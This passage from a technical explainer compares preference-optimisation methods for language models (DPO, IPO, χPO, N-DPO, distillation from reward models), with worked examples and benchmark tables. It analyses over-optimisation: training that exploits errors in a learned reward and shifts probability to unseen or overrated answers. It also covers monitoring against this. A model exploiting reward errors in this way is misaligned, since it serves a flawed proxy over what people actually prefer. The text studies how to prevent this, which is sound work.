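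In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability relative to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reference model enters the loss only through this difference, with no term that computes the KL divergence. If people chose the preferred answer 90% of the time, the loss would be lowest when the difference reached $\log 9/\beta$, or about 22 nats at $\beta=0.1$. But most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever $\beta$ is. $\beta$ then only determines how quickly the gradient shrinks. IPO avoids this by using a squared loss, which is lowest when the difference is $1/\beta$.

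### How an unseen answer gains most of the probability

Im and colleagues give an example in which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to answers A, B and C. The only training pair has B as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one, so C never appears in training. The table adds two possible outcomes of training to their example, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Before | C unchanged | C takes over |
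| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (dispreferred) | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| B (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.636 | 0.10 |
| C (unseen) | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| N-DPO's added penalty | 0 | 0 | 3.42λ |

Suppose two training outcomes both make answer B ten times as likely as answer A, but only one makes a third answer, C, likely. The DPO loss is the same in both, even if C is harmful and the outcome that makes it likely is therefore much worse. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

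Contradictory data make this worse. In another example by Rafailov and colleagues, one annotator prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second. Splitting the probability equally between the two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does giving all of it to a third answer that neither annotator saw. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

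An explicit KL term over all answers would separate the two outcomes in the table, but it averages over prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. If one prompt in 1,000 changes by 20 nats and the others don't change, the average is only 0.02 nats. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour considerably within a small KL budget, while other changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

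### A penalty that grows faster

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of risk and propose adding the *χ² divergence*:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Moving all the probability to the 1-in-100,000 answer gives a divergence of about 50,000 by this measure, compared with 11.5 nats of KL. The paper's method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer's probability ratio. The best solution can then multiply an answer's probability by at most roughly $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, while a KL penalty alone allows about $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

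In the three-answer example, the χPO loss is 0.491 if C is unchanged and 0.559 if C takes over. The better outcome has the lower loss, even though C doesn't appear in this loss either.

They illustrate the difference with a safe answer that has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, but neither appears in the data, so the learned reward may have them the wrong way round. All other answers are worth 0. Here are the best solutions if that happens and each rare answer has a reference probability of 0.005:

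| Objective | Safe answer | Overrated answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| χ² and KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

At $\beta=0.1$, training makes the model worse despite the KL penalty. Doubling $\beta$ fixes most of this problem, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which DPO does badly at every $\beta$.

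#### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theoretical guarantee compares χPO with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, the true reward of the trained model falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could produce, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $V$ a limit on differences in the implicit reward. The important quantity is $C$, which measures how poorly the reference model covers $\pi^*$. $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives half the time, and 100,000 for one that always gives the 1-in-100,000 answer. So χPO should do nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model already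 gives fairly often. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The set of possible models must also contain the best solution, and implicit rewards must stay within fixed limits, which clipping can enforce. In many public datasets, models other than the reference model wrote the answers, which violates the second assumption. The best $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities, and the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards range over 5 units. The result is therefore better evidence about which penalty to use than about how much data a project needs.

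#### How χPO did in practice

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the same Reddit summarisation task. The table shows win rates in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
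| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, one pass with $\beta=0.05$, the two methods are practically equal. χPO degrades less with longer training or a badly chosen $\beta$, though its win rate also fell by more than 8 points after four passes. Part of this advantage may come from stronger regularisation, because χPO stays closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$.

### Learning from a reward model's scores

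A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, instead have the language model learn from an explicit reward model. With a squared loss, this means fitting the implicit reward difference to the explicit one:

$$\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)]-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)^2$$

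If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher and $\beta=0.1$, the target is a difference of 10 nats, and a larger difference increases the loss. A reward model can also score new answers, so training isn't limited to the pairs that people labelled.

If the training pairs cover all possible answers and the fit is perfect, the trained model is the best solution to the KL-penalised objective for that reward model, even if the reward model is wrong. With a limited set of pairs, the loss still constrains only the differences between paired answers, so an unseen answer can gain probability.

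Some methods try to allow for reward errors by assuming the worst about poorly covered answers. One group does this by adding a supervised term to DPO, and Huang and colleagues place part of Fisch and colleagues' work in that group. The existing guarantees for the group require the set of possible models to be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two models' output probabilities is also in the set. Language models of a fixed size don't generally meet this requirement, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail without it.

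Methods that repeatedly generate and label new answers often beat ordinary DPO. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) attributes much of this advantage to their explicit preference model, based on controlled experiments. Zhang's method, DP3O, trains such a model first and then distils its preference probabilities into the language model. These probabilities are less noisy than yes-or-no labels, which lets Zhang prove a tighter bound on errors with new data than for DPO trained on such labels. A systematic error in the preference model would still carry over to the language model.

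### Keeping the pair's total probability steady

N-DPO's penalty on changes in the pair's total probability would discourage the shift of probability to C in the three-answer example. The protection is less direct for long answers. Two answers of 100 tokens, each token with a probability of 0.5, have a combined probability of about $10^{-30}$, so keeping that total steady leaves almost all the probability free to move among other answers. Averaging over tokens makes the penalty usable, but the penalty then no longer measures how much probability the unseen answers have.

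The next table shows the average change, in percentage points, on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks for the three models that Im and colleagues trained. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |
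| DPO with a supervised term | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

N-DPO therefore reduced the alignment tax compared with DPO, and also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. N-SimPO's results were less consistent. For OLMo, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered the benchmark average, and for Llama it did the reverse. Performance dropped when Im and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the averaging over tokens.

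All these runs made a single pass through the data. They show that N-DPO gives a better model after one pass, but not whether it delays or prevents the later fall in quality. Testing that would require a comparison across training lengths and values of $\beta$, like the one for χPO.

### When a KL penalty or early stopping is enough

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that runs with the same KL divergence had the same gold score, whatever the strength of their KL penalty. The penalty acted much like early stopping, in that it could keep a run from passing the peak gold score but did not improve the trade-off between quality and divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

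Some models trained without a special penalty barely over-optimised. The largest Pythia model declined little or not at all with IPO, and standard DPO maintained its performance over nine passes in the ECHO experiments. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs at $\beta=0.05$ peaked about halfway through the first pass, so stopping there would have avoided most of the damage. In PAO's search experiments, a moderate KL weight worked better than none or a large one.

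A plain KL penalty or DPO's built-in constraint can therefore be enough if developers choose $\beta$ well and stop training early enough, but getting both right takes repeated training runs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that offline preference methods are highly sensitive to $\beta$ and that tuning it takes a lot of resources. χPO is most attractive when a team lacks the resources for a careful search.

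### What to monitor

The training loss isn't a good guide to when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the loss and win rate, and ranking accuracy was similarly uninformative, as in the ECHO experiments. The most useful measurement is the quality of newly generated answers to held-out prompts, taken at several points during the first pass through the training data. The judge should be independent of the reward or labelling model used in training, because a judge with the same weaknesses would overrate the same bad answers. Humans should also check some of its judgements.

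KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ at the same gold score. The highest KL values on individual prompts matter as well as the average, and the test prompts should include some from outside the preference data. For DPO, the KL divergence can be the same whether likelihood displacement is benign or catastrophic, so it also helps to sample answers and check for each kind.
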